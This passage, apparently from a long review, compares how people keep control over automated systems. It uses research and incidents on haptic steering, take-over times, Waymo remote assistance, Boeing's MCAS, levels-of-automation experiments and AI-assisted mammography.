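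The ratings did support the prediction that the driver would feel less understood by the car the more she and the motor worked against each other, although the car was only following a path recorded in advance and could not understand her. Contrary to prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues suggest that a large, late correction may feel more like control than a small, early one. If so, a driver's feeling of control is a poor guide to how safely she is driving.

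The experiment favours haptic control in situations where the machine is wrong and the driver can see that it is. George and colleagues want future experiments to cover the opposite case, where the machine has information the driver lacks, such as the presence of a vehicle in her blind spot. A wheel that she can easily overpower would then let her override the machine when it was right. The traded system was also simple and gave no audible warnings. Every automated drive contained a failure, and each participant drove for only about 14 minutes, so nobody had time to grow complacent.

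### Who has the last word

The guidelines that Abbink and colleagues describe leave final authority with the person, but not all the systems in Cimolino and Graham's survey follow them. With surgical robots, the surgeon has ultimate authority. The robot may filter out her hand tremor or stop her from cutting too far, but it never makes a cut that she has not begun. In many powered wheelchairs, by contrast, the computer interprets the user's commands and may override them, because the designers expect her to make mistakes. In some lane-keeping systems the driver supervises the AI, in others the AI supervises the driver, and in a few each supervises the other.

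Cimolino and Graham attribute such differences to designers' assumptions about each party's abilities. A wheelchair user who has trouble with a joystick may well want a computer to correct her steering. But she may see perfectly well, and a computer that treats a table as an obstacle could keep her from sitting down to dinner. Her difficulty in carrying out decisions does not justify taking those decisions away from her.

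Even if a person has final control, the system has to interpret her input. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, consider an autonomous car that still has pedals. If the passenger presses the accelerator, she presumably wants to go faster. When she lifts her foot, she may want to slow down, or she may want the car to choose the speed again. Similarly, if she changes the route, she may want the change only for today's journey, or she may have a new workplace.

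Schmidt and Herrmann also warn against overrides that last until somebody cancels them. Lorry drivers who switch off automatic distance braking and forget to switch it on again regularly cause motorway accidents. Schmidt and Herrmann recommend limiting an override's effect, making it simple to end, and showing clearly how the person and the machine are dividing control.

If the time limit on an override is too short, the automation can resume steering before the hazard has passed. In the Delft experiment, a driver who relaxed her grip for a second while still beside the motorcyclist would have felt the motor begin to steer back to its faulty path. Four participants complained of having to readapt after abrupt takeovers. George and colleagues recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene and allocating authority clearly. An override might therefore end when the hazard has passed instead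 of after a fixed time, but in this case the machine had not detected the hazard.

### Whose action it was

Blending can make it impossible to tell from a vehicle's movements who did what. Suppose a car that gives the driver and the machine equal shares of control turns 4 degrees left. The driver may have steered 10 degrees left and the machine 2 degrees right, or the machine may have steered 10 degrees left and the driver 2 degrees right. To tell which, an investigator needs a record of both commands and of the shares at that moment. Even a complete record may not show who was responsible for the turn, because each party was reacting to the other. A driver may have steered hard to the left only because the machine was pulling to the right.

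The person's own account can be wrong too. Cimolino and Graham describe a modified version of Wired Muscle, a device that electrically stimulates the forearm muscles so that the user's hand closes on a falling ruler sooner than it could on its own. If the hand closes before the user notices the ruler falling, she may not feel that she caught it. The designers therefore delayed the stimulation enough to preserve that feeling while still improving her reaction time, so she can feel fully in control of a catch she could not have made alone.

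In the Delft experiment, one participant felt less responsible when the haptic wheel seemed to force a move. Another felt less responsible under traded control because they had let go of the wheel. Both had the same duty to supervise the car. George and colleagues propose that cars should signal what they are about to do through touch, sight or sound. This should help drivers recognise which movements are the car's, at least while they are happening.

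### The cost of interruptions

Asking the user keeps her in charge of a decision, but it also distracts her from what she is doing. In the LookOut example, suppose she is concentrating so hard that the interruption lowers the value of asking by a further 0.2, whether or not she wants the appointment. Asking is then worth 0.4 + 0.2p and is never the best option. The machine should do nothing when p is below about 0.53 and act when it is above. At p = 0.6, it would have asked her before, but now it acts without asking.

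If a designer accounts only for the distraction caused by questions, the machine can therefore ask less often and make more decisions itself. Horvitz points out that unwanted actions are distracting too. If this lowers their utility by a further 0.2, the threshold for acting rises to 0.6, and asking is best only between about 0.57 and 0.6. The user still loses most of the decisions she would have made when less busy, but the machine more often leaves things as they are.

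It may be better for a system to ask the user later. Horvitz recorded how long people spent reading a message before they turned to their calendars. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. It could also learn a particular user's habits. The delay makes an interruption less disruptive and leaves the decision with the user, but it suits email much better than driving, where the question may no longer matter two seconds later.

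Horvitz also tried to make unwanted offers easy to refuse. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew it. It treated silence as a refusal, unlike a machine at level 6 of the ten-level scale, which goes ahead unless somebody objects. When LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

Schmidt and Herrmann apply similar ideas to systems that run mostly by themselves. They want such systems to need as little attention as possible between interventions, and to learn from repeated corrections so that the user does not have to keep making them. But they also want the user to understand what the system is doing and when she can change it. That requires feedback, which takes attention, but if the system never interrupts her, she may not realize there was anything to decide.

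## Automatic control

The control mode depends only on whether anybody can affect the outcome in time, so a car full of people can be under automatic control. A remotely piloted aircraft has nobody on board but is under manual control if somebody on the ground is flying it.

### Two seconds to take over

Suppose a level 2 car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and fails to detect a stationary lorry that comes into view 60 metres ahead. It will reach the lorry in two seconds. The driver has to react, and the car has to respond to the driver, within that time.

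*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control, measured from a warning or a critical event to the first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds, but even then the average driver would respond only after the car had hit the lorry.

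Drivers can respond faster than this when they have less time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. But a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop from this speed, so even a quick driver would hit the lorry.

| Driver starts braking after | Speed on reaching the lorry |
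|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Stops just short |
| 1.14 seconds | 22 metres per second |
| 2.25 seconds | 30 metres per second |
| 2.72 seconds | 30 metres per second |

The quick driver can make the collision less severe by braking, but she cannot prevent it. Swerving takes less distance than stopping. If the next lane is clear and the car can move two metres sideways in a second, she has one second to start turning the wheel.

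Real drivers may do worse than the averages suggest. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, but a driver on the road may face only one emergency. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. A quick response isn't necessarily a good one either, since some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

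An earlier warning would help more. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to start braking needs about 138 metres to stop, which at this speed means 4.6 seconds' warning. One who takes six seconds needs about 236 metres, or nearly eight seconds' warning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead, and expect new kinds of alarm to help less. They do not specify a safe warning time, because their data are averages and collisions depend on the slowest responses.

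With two seconds' warning, the driver is only nominally supervising the car in this collision. She may still effectively supervise it during the rest of the journey. If she could have slowed down in fog a minute earlier, she had some control over how much time she would have to react when the lorry appeared.

### Control before and after the event

People can set limits on an automatic system beforehand, investigate its failures afterwards, or withdraw it from service. Manheim and Homewood classify reviews done afterwards as oversight rather than control. An audit can find a failure, but it prevents the next one only if someone then changes the system or restricts its use.

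Firlej and Taeihagh describe American policy on autonomous weapons as relying heavily on control by design. The 2012 directive they examine requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and focuses on checking and testing weapons before use. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot carry out an attack as its operator intended should break off or seek further instructions. Designers must therefore decide in advance when the operator will regain control.

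The driverless taxi company Waymo shows how slowly this kind of control can work. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else.

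The company and the state had closed a control loop, but the first correction did not work and it took months to find that out. The freeway ban is cruder but probably more reliable, because a limit set beforehand depends on the machine's ability to tell when it applies. A car mostly needs a map to stay off freeways, whereas to stay out of an active work zone it has to recognise one, which these cars had failed to do.

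People can also impose some limits much faster. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials tell a company to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. That is fast enough to give officials some control over whether taxis stay away from a spreading fire, but far too slow to prevent a collision.

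### What designers can foresee

An airbag is a clear case of automatic control. It has to inflate within about a twentieth of a second, and a person needs several times as long just to react to a signal. But the airbag can do only one thing, and its designers can specify which sensor readings should trigger it. They may choose the wrong readings for some crashes, but they know what the airbag will do if it fires.

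The designers of a driverless taxi can set its speed limit and service area, but they cannot list the manoeuvres it will make among thousands of other road users. Firlej and Taeihagh note that writers often call simple mechanical responses "automatic", more complex rule-based systems "automated", and systems with some ability to learn "autonomous", although many machines fall in between. Control by design depends on how well the designer can predict the machine's behaviour in the conditions where people will use it. A few simple rules can produce unexpected behaviour if they interact with a faulty sensor, and a learning system may be fairly safe if it can only choose between harmless actions.

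When designers cannot predict what a machine will do, they have to rely on testing, which gives them a failure rate but little assurance about any particular occasion. Suppose a company tests its cars in 1,000 different work zones without a failure. Even if the test zones resemble the real ones, the true failure rate could statistically still be as high as about 0.3%. A fleet that meets 10,000 work zones a week could then fail in about 30 of them.

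Manheim and Homewood go further, arguing that limits can replace human supervision only if designers have formally described every relevant situation, which they cannot do when the context changes or nothing restricts what the system may do. No driverless taxi could meet this standard on a public road. The argument is more useful as a warning about AI agents with broad access to tools, whose designers may be unable to list even the kinds of harm to guard against.

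### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Staff in distant offices support driverless taxis. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Most replied that their staff advise the vehicle but never drive it. In its reply, the self-driving lorry company Aurora compares them to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely, and that if nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

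| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path when the vehicle asks |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph had never been used outside training |
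| Tesla | Advise, change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and none of them continuously watched a car. If every car were on the road and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could handle at most about three requests per car per hour. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that agents answer within seconds and that the requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. The taxi is therefore under automatic control when a collision is two seconds away.

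A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 fits this description. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. In its account, America's National Transportation Safety Board mentions a remote agent only after the impact, when the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

The answer changes if the car has stopped and can wait. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, earlier in the month of publication. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody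 was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

Here a person affected the outcome in time, so the decision to drive on was not under automatic control. It was closer to advisory control with the roles reversed, since the person advised and the machine acted. The agent had influence but could not have started the exchange, and saw the scene only through the car's question and any images sent with it. The car had also been behaving correctly before it sent its question.

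Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. The assurance is weakest when a car requests help with something it cannot resolve itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The report also suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. This seems a less likely explanation, because the car was standing still and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

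All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving depends on human answers. The calculation for Waymo gives only an upper limit, and even a rare request may concern the decision that matters most.

### MCAS

Boeing left a flight software function called MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual. If a sensor showed the aircraft's nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

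On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane flying from Jakarta. The pilots used switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, and MCAS stopped, but a few seconds later it pushed the nose down again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

The pilots could reverse each push within seconds, and two switches beside them would have stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and they used those switches and landed safely. A person could therefore intervene in time, unlike with an airbag. The pilots and MCAS took turns moving the same stabiliser in opposite directions, which looks more like a form of traded control.

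But a person also needs time to work out what is happening, and how much she needs depends on what she knows. Boeing expected pilots to treat the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure. But a runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, while MCAS stopped and started, and the false sensor readings were setting off other warnings at the same time. Boeing was counting on the pilots as a safeguard while withholding a fact that would have made their diagnosis much faster. As a result, the second crew faced something close to automatic control in practice.

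After the accident, Boeing told pilots about the danger and reminded them of the switches, but this was not enough either. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches when MCAS activated after another sensor failure. The aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored electrical power to it, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The switches could still stop MCAS, but by then the crew also needed another way to move the stabiliser back.

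### The case for leaving people out

Automatic control is the only option when events happen faster than people can react, as with an airbag. It also avoids lapses of attention like those in the permission-prompt study, which matter even when there is plenty of time.

Waymo reports in its letter that, across 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. After the Santa Monica collision, the company said that an attentive human driver would have hit the student at about 14 mph, considerably faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026). That estimate comes from Waymo's own model and assumes that the human would have been driving at a similar speed when the student appeared, but a more cautious driver might have slowed down beforehand.

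Cars that run the same software share both improvements and mistakes. A software update can improve how thousands of cars handle a confusing work zone, whereas a human driver who learns to recognise one improves only their own driving. But three Waymo cars also entered the same closure on the same day, which would be an unlikely coincidence for three independent drivers who each rarely made that mistake. A low average accident rate can therefore hide the risk that many cars will fail together when conditions change.

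The other main objection is that nobody can take over when the machine meets something its designers did not expect. A supervisor who needs 2.72 seconds to take over cannot help with a hazard two seconds away, but she may be very useful with a flooded road that she can see from 300 metres. If a designer removes her because she cannot help with the closer hazard, the machine has to handle the flooded road as well.

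A taxi can often stop instead of relying on that fallback, which gives remote staff time to help. Stopping works well on a quiet street, but a stopped car on a freeway may be a hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. How much a designer can safely automate therefore depends partly on whether the machine can reach a safe state without help and stay in it until somebody arrives.

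## How performance changes with the degree of human control

Automating more of a task can improve usual performance but also leave the person less able to cope when the machine fails. A fair comparison of control modes has to measure both effects. Few experiments compare the five modes directly. Most vary how many functions a computer performs, and some then switch the computer off to see how people manage without it.

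### Taking over from a computer

Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when automation has left her so little to do that she struggles to resume the task. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied this with a navigation task in which people worked with an expert system, a program built on rules from human specialists. When the system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. The amount of control people had kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work, since people who accept a route may never think about the alternatives they would have to consider if they picked it themselves.

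*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) examined which part of the work people need to keep. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to clear, so the students needed a strategy. Each of ten levels of automation divided the work differently between student and computer. The table shows six of these levels with their original labels, which don't exactly match the control modes of the same name.

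| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

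Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer handed the whole task back three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student about the situation.

While the computer was working, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate options. It made no significant difference whether the student or the computer made the final selection.

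*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment, and also reports what happened after the automation failed. Having the computer carry out the chosen actions helped most during normal operation but harmed recovery when the computer stopped. A designer who looked only at normal operation would therefore have automated the function that people most needed to keep.

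Two other results conflict with the simple rule that more human control is better. Students had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer made the selection, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. Performance was also worse when the student and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Comparing two sets of options takes time, and the boxes kept moving. This suggests that interactive control can hurt performance in fast tasks, although planners with more time might well benefit from a second set of options.

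The experiment was limited because it spread thirty people over ten levels, which left little data on each. The computer also handed the task back openly, so the students had to resume work but not discover a hidden fault. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had the harder problem of noticing that anything was wrong.

### Keeping the decision to fire

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) measured how automating one of three tasks affected performance on the other two. Twelve pilots, with an average of 1,183 flying hours, used a simulator in which they had to follow a flight path, correct lights and gauges that moved out of their normal range, and destroy targets on the ground.

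The pilots always did the first two tasks by hand. Under full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and fired, while the pilot could only watch. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot approved each shot by checking the computer's choice and releasing the weapon.

| | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a light or gauge | 3.28 seconds | 3.81 seconds |
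| Following the path | Better than manual | Best |
| Pilots' own ratings of workload | No clear difference from manual | No clear difference from manual |

Pilots responded to the gauges about half a second sooner when they still had to fire the weapon themselves than under full automation. Hancock takes this as support for leaving pilots in control of weapon release, but the evidence is thin because neither response time differed significantly from the manual one, and pilots followed the path most accurately under full automation. Which arrangement was better overall depends on whether a slightly more accurate path matters more than responding half a second sooner, and that would differ between a low pass over hills and a flight at high altitude.

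The experiment's design may also explain part of the delay. To stop pilots from ignoring the automated task, the experimenters told them they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. Keeping count takes attention, and pilots didn't have to do it under partial automation. Real supervisors also have to keep track of what their machines have done, so this extra demand could be part of supervision itself, but a different reporting duty might have taken more or less attention.

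The pilots were very good at spotting errors. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target, and only one pilot's count under full automation was wrong. But they watched for no more than six minutes, and a target appeared about once a minute, so their attention was unlikely to lapse as it might on a long patrol where nothing happened.

### The lumberjack effect

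The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the pattern in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, as they recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if the computer did more within one function, such as analysing information, or also took on later functions, such as choosing an action.

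Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects in a form that could be combined, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three systems make three pairs. If performance improves with each step up in automation, all three pairs are in the same order and tau is 1. If one pair is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If performance falls with each step, tau is −1. The results, averaged across experiments, were:

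| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The loss after a breakdown was statistically significant, the loss in awareness was only just significant, and the fall in workload narrowly missed significance. Tau measures only how consistent the direction of an effect is, so a value of −0.34 could reflect many small losses or many large ones.

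The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared computers that only gathered or analysed information with computers that also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who still have to choose the action must understand the situation, and they need that understanding when the computer stops. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks.

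If the boundary is real, it falls within advisory control, between systems that present information and systems that recommend an action. A monitor that flags a patient's abnormal readings leaves the doctor to work out a treatment, while one that recommends a drug does this for her. She has the same formal control in both cases, but she may be much less prepared to manage without the monitor if she is used to the second kind.

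Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that with a little automation people get 90% of cases right while the machine works and 80% when it fails, and that with a lot of automation the figures are 96% and 50%. If the machine fails in a proportion f of cases, more automation gives more correct answers when

0.06 × (1 − f) > 0.30 × f

which means when f is below about 17%. If a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit drops to about 2%. A highly automated system can therefore be the better choice even though people recover from its failures badly, provided that those failures are rare enough.

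### Tests with professional operators

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that these four gave little support to the trade-off. With more automation, airline pilots in a realistic simulator did better in routine work, while military staff routing simulated drones did worse. More automation had no consistent effect on any measure for air traffic controllers or for the people in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

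Cummings and Mitchell found no effect, but their experiment may have been too small to detect one. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to doubt that results from students transfer to a control room. Licensed operators have years of experience with the underlying process and may notice it going wrong whatever the computer is doing, whereas students learn the task in a few hours and have only the computer's behaviour to go on.

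In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had eight licensed crews carry out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator, both by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close another valve before the plant lost too much coolant.

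More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the stuck valve or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They mainly objected that the valve had failed and the procedure system had not. A system that helps people manage faults may help them more when it does more, as long as it keeps working. The lumberjack effect concerns a procedure system that disappears or tells the crew to take a wrong step. The experiment also did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault.

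They also questioned how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, so the ratings could reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its state at the time. The crews' own ratings of how far the automation had put them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

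Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a difference. The two researchers later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out. Every scenario included a stuck valve, so the crews might have learned to expect one, but they still varied a good deal in how soon they found the solution, and some never did.

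The dispute depends partly on what counts as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. On flight 1951, the autothrottle worked as its designers intended but relied on a false altimeter reading. Many experiments have used a computer breakdown as the failure, but a definition that covers only such breakdowns would exclude that accident.

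The nuclear experiment is therefore decent evidence that automating a procedure does not necessarily make experienced crews worse at handling plant faults. It is much weaker evidence about how they would cope if the procedure system presented a wrong instruction as correct, since licensed operators may be prone to automation bias too.

Studies of ordinary drivers also have mixed results, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025), who set out to combine them in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

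### AI and radiologists

Breast cancer screening provides a much larger test of routine performance, with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without AI. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms, and in earlier interim results the AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If two people would otherwise have read every scan, that leaves about 1.1 human readings per scan.

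Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, mostly because it found more cancers and much less because fewer turned up later. The cancers that screening missed, meaning those that doctors diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose that 1,000 cancers had come to light in the group without AI, 738 at screening and 262 afterwards. Taking the 12% at face value, about 230 would have appeared afterwards in an AI-supported group of the same size. Screening must then have found about 950 to catch 80.5% of the total.

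The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement finds more cancers with less human work. Finding a cancer earlier often helps, but some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to matter, or might have been found in good time at the next screening. Measuring how many lives the arrangement saves will require longer follow-up.

This was close to advisory control, since radiologists still read the scans. The result is better than the laboratory experiments might suggest, but those experiments agree on the part of the trade-off that the trial measured, which is performance while the automation is working. The trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening. It did not test how the same radiologists would do after the AI was taken away, or when they were deliberately given wrong advice.

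### When a person improves on the machine

The trial also compared the combination only with radiologists, and not with the AI alone. A person and a machine together can do better than the person and still do worse than the machine. Suppose that, in a simple yes-or-no task, the machine is right in 90% of cases and the person in 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
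|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the person has to decide whose answer to use. If she always follows the machine, they get 90 cases right. If she overrules it, she can correct up to 8 of its mistakes, but she can also spoil up to 18 of its correct answers. Suppose she corrects 4 and spoils 8. They then get 86 right, which is better than her own 80 but worse than the machine's 90. A hospital that compared her results before and after she started using the machine would call it a success, and would not notice that always following the machine would have given four more correct answers in every hundred.

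The more the machine outperforms her, the better she has to be at recognising its mistakes. If she corrects half of its 8 mistakes, she must wrongly change fewer than 4 of its 18 correct answers, or about one in five, to improve on the machine's results. If she and the machine were each right 80% of the time, there would be 16 cases of each kind, and she would only have to do better than guessing.

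A person checking a machine's work can use what she knows about the situation as well as her skill at the task. She may know that a patient has had an operation that changes how the scan looks, or that an AI agent is about to delete a folder she still needs. But people and machines may find the same cases difficult. If the machine makes 10 mistakes and she would get 6 of those cases wrong too, she can correct only 4. In the permission-prompt study, the testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

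This calculation assumes that the person and the machine each give a complete answer and that one answer must be chosen. In many tasks, a person can instead combine parts of both. Somebody writing a report can use a machine's summary of the background, discard its conclusion and add an interview of her own, so she can benefit from a machine that is worse than she is overall. The students with the drifting boxes could in theory have combined ideas in the same way, but they had only seconds to do so.

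### Losing skill over time

A person can lose track of a task in minutes, but skill fades over months or years. Kaber and Endsley list both among the consequences of removing an operator from direct control. Their experiment could show only that people lose track, since forty minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to do something. Hancock's study of pilots has the same limitation. Bainbridge's argument that supervisors lose the ability to take over therefore needs evidence from people who have used a machine for a long time and then have to work without it.

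There is reason to expect a similar loss in people who only take advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI meant to support a decision often automates it by accident. The decision-maker becomes a passive supervisor, and may reflect and learn less. An experienced radiologist might lose some of her skill, while a trainee who had always read scans with AI might never acquire it, so the trainee's record would show no decline.

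A hospital could measure skill loss by testing its doctors without AI before it introduces the software and again a year later, and comparing them with doctors elsewhere who never used it. Without that comparison, a drop in performance might reflect harder cases or busier clinics. The doctors would also need to know in advance that the AI was off, because otherwise the results would reflect both lost skill and the habit of waiting for a prompt.

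AI can still be worth using even if it weakens a doctor's own skill. Suppose a doctor used to find 74% of cancers unaided, finds 80% with AI, and after a year can find only 70% without it. Her detection rate is 6 percentage points higher than before when the AI is available and 4 points lower when it is not, so she finds more cancers overall as long as it is available more than 40% of the time. The loss of skill is more serious if she needs that skill to notice when the AI is wrong, because her 80% detection rate would then start to fall too, even with the same software always available.

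## Is interactive control becoming more common, and why

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) recommend that people work with AI as part of a team instead of only supervising it. Whether people are moving towards interactive control is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether one measures the number of interactive jobs or their share of all jobs. If an office goes from 100 jobs a week, 40 of them interactive, to 1,000 jobs, 200 of them interactive, the number of interactive jobs rises fivefold but their share falls from 40% to 20%.

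### Reasons to expect more interaction

One reason is that people now use automation for tasks it can do only in part. A person has to do the rest, and it may not be clear in advance which part that will be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This reason may be temporary for any given task, because a better agent might do the whole task. In that case, interactive control will keep growing only if new partly automated tasks appear faster than agents learn to do the old ones alone.

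People also work out what they want as they go. Somebody who asks for a chart of sales may realise when she sees it that she needed profits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A typical session had about four turns, each with a prompt from the user followed by around ten actions from the agent, so the user had several chances to revise the goal. But supervisors set goals too, so the split between planning and execution doesn't show that control was interactive. Users who knew the subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices, perhaps because the more knowledgeable users could say what they wanted at the start.

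Ordinary language makes questions easier to ask. An alarm can alert an operator to a problem, but an AI agent can explain the difference between two designs and ask which she prefers. Tsamados and colleagues argue that people have to step in regularly when they direct a model through conversation, and that a fixed division of tasks fails when circumstances change unexpectedly. Conversation lets them reassign tasks when this happens. But people can also use ordinary language to give an agent one long instruction and then leave it to work unsupervised.

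Some evidence suggests that people want to correct a machine without taking over its work. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, by Følstad, Engen and colleagues, reports interviews with people who developed or used systems for air traffic, public emergencies and crowd evacuation. One emergency manager wanted software that could "do some of the thinking for us" but that staff could stop when they needed to improvise. Supervisory control can also let staff stop the software, so this is only weak evidence that people want interactive control.

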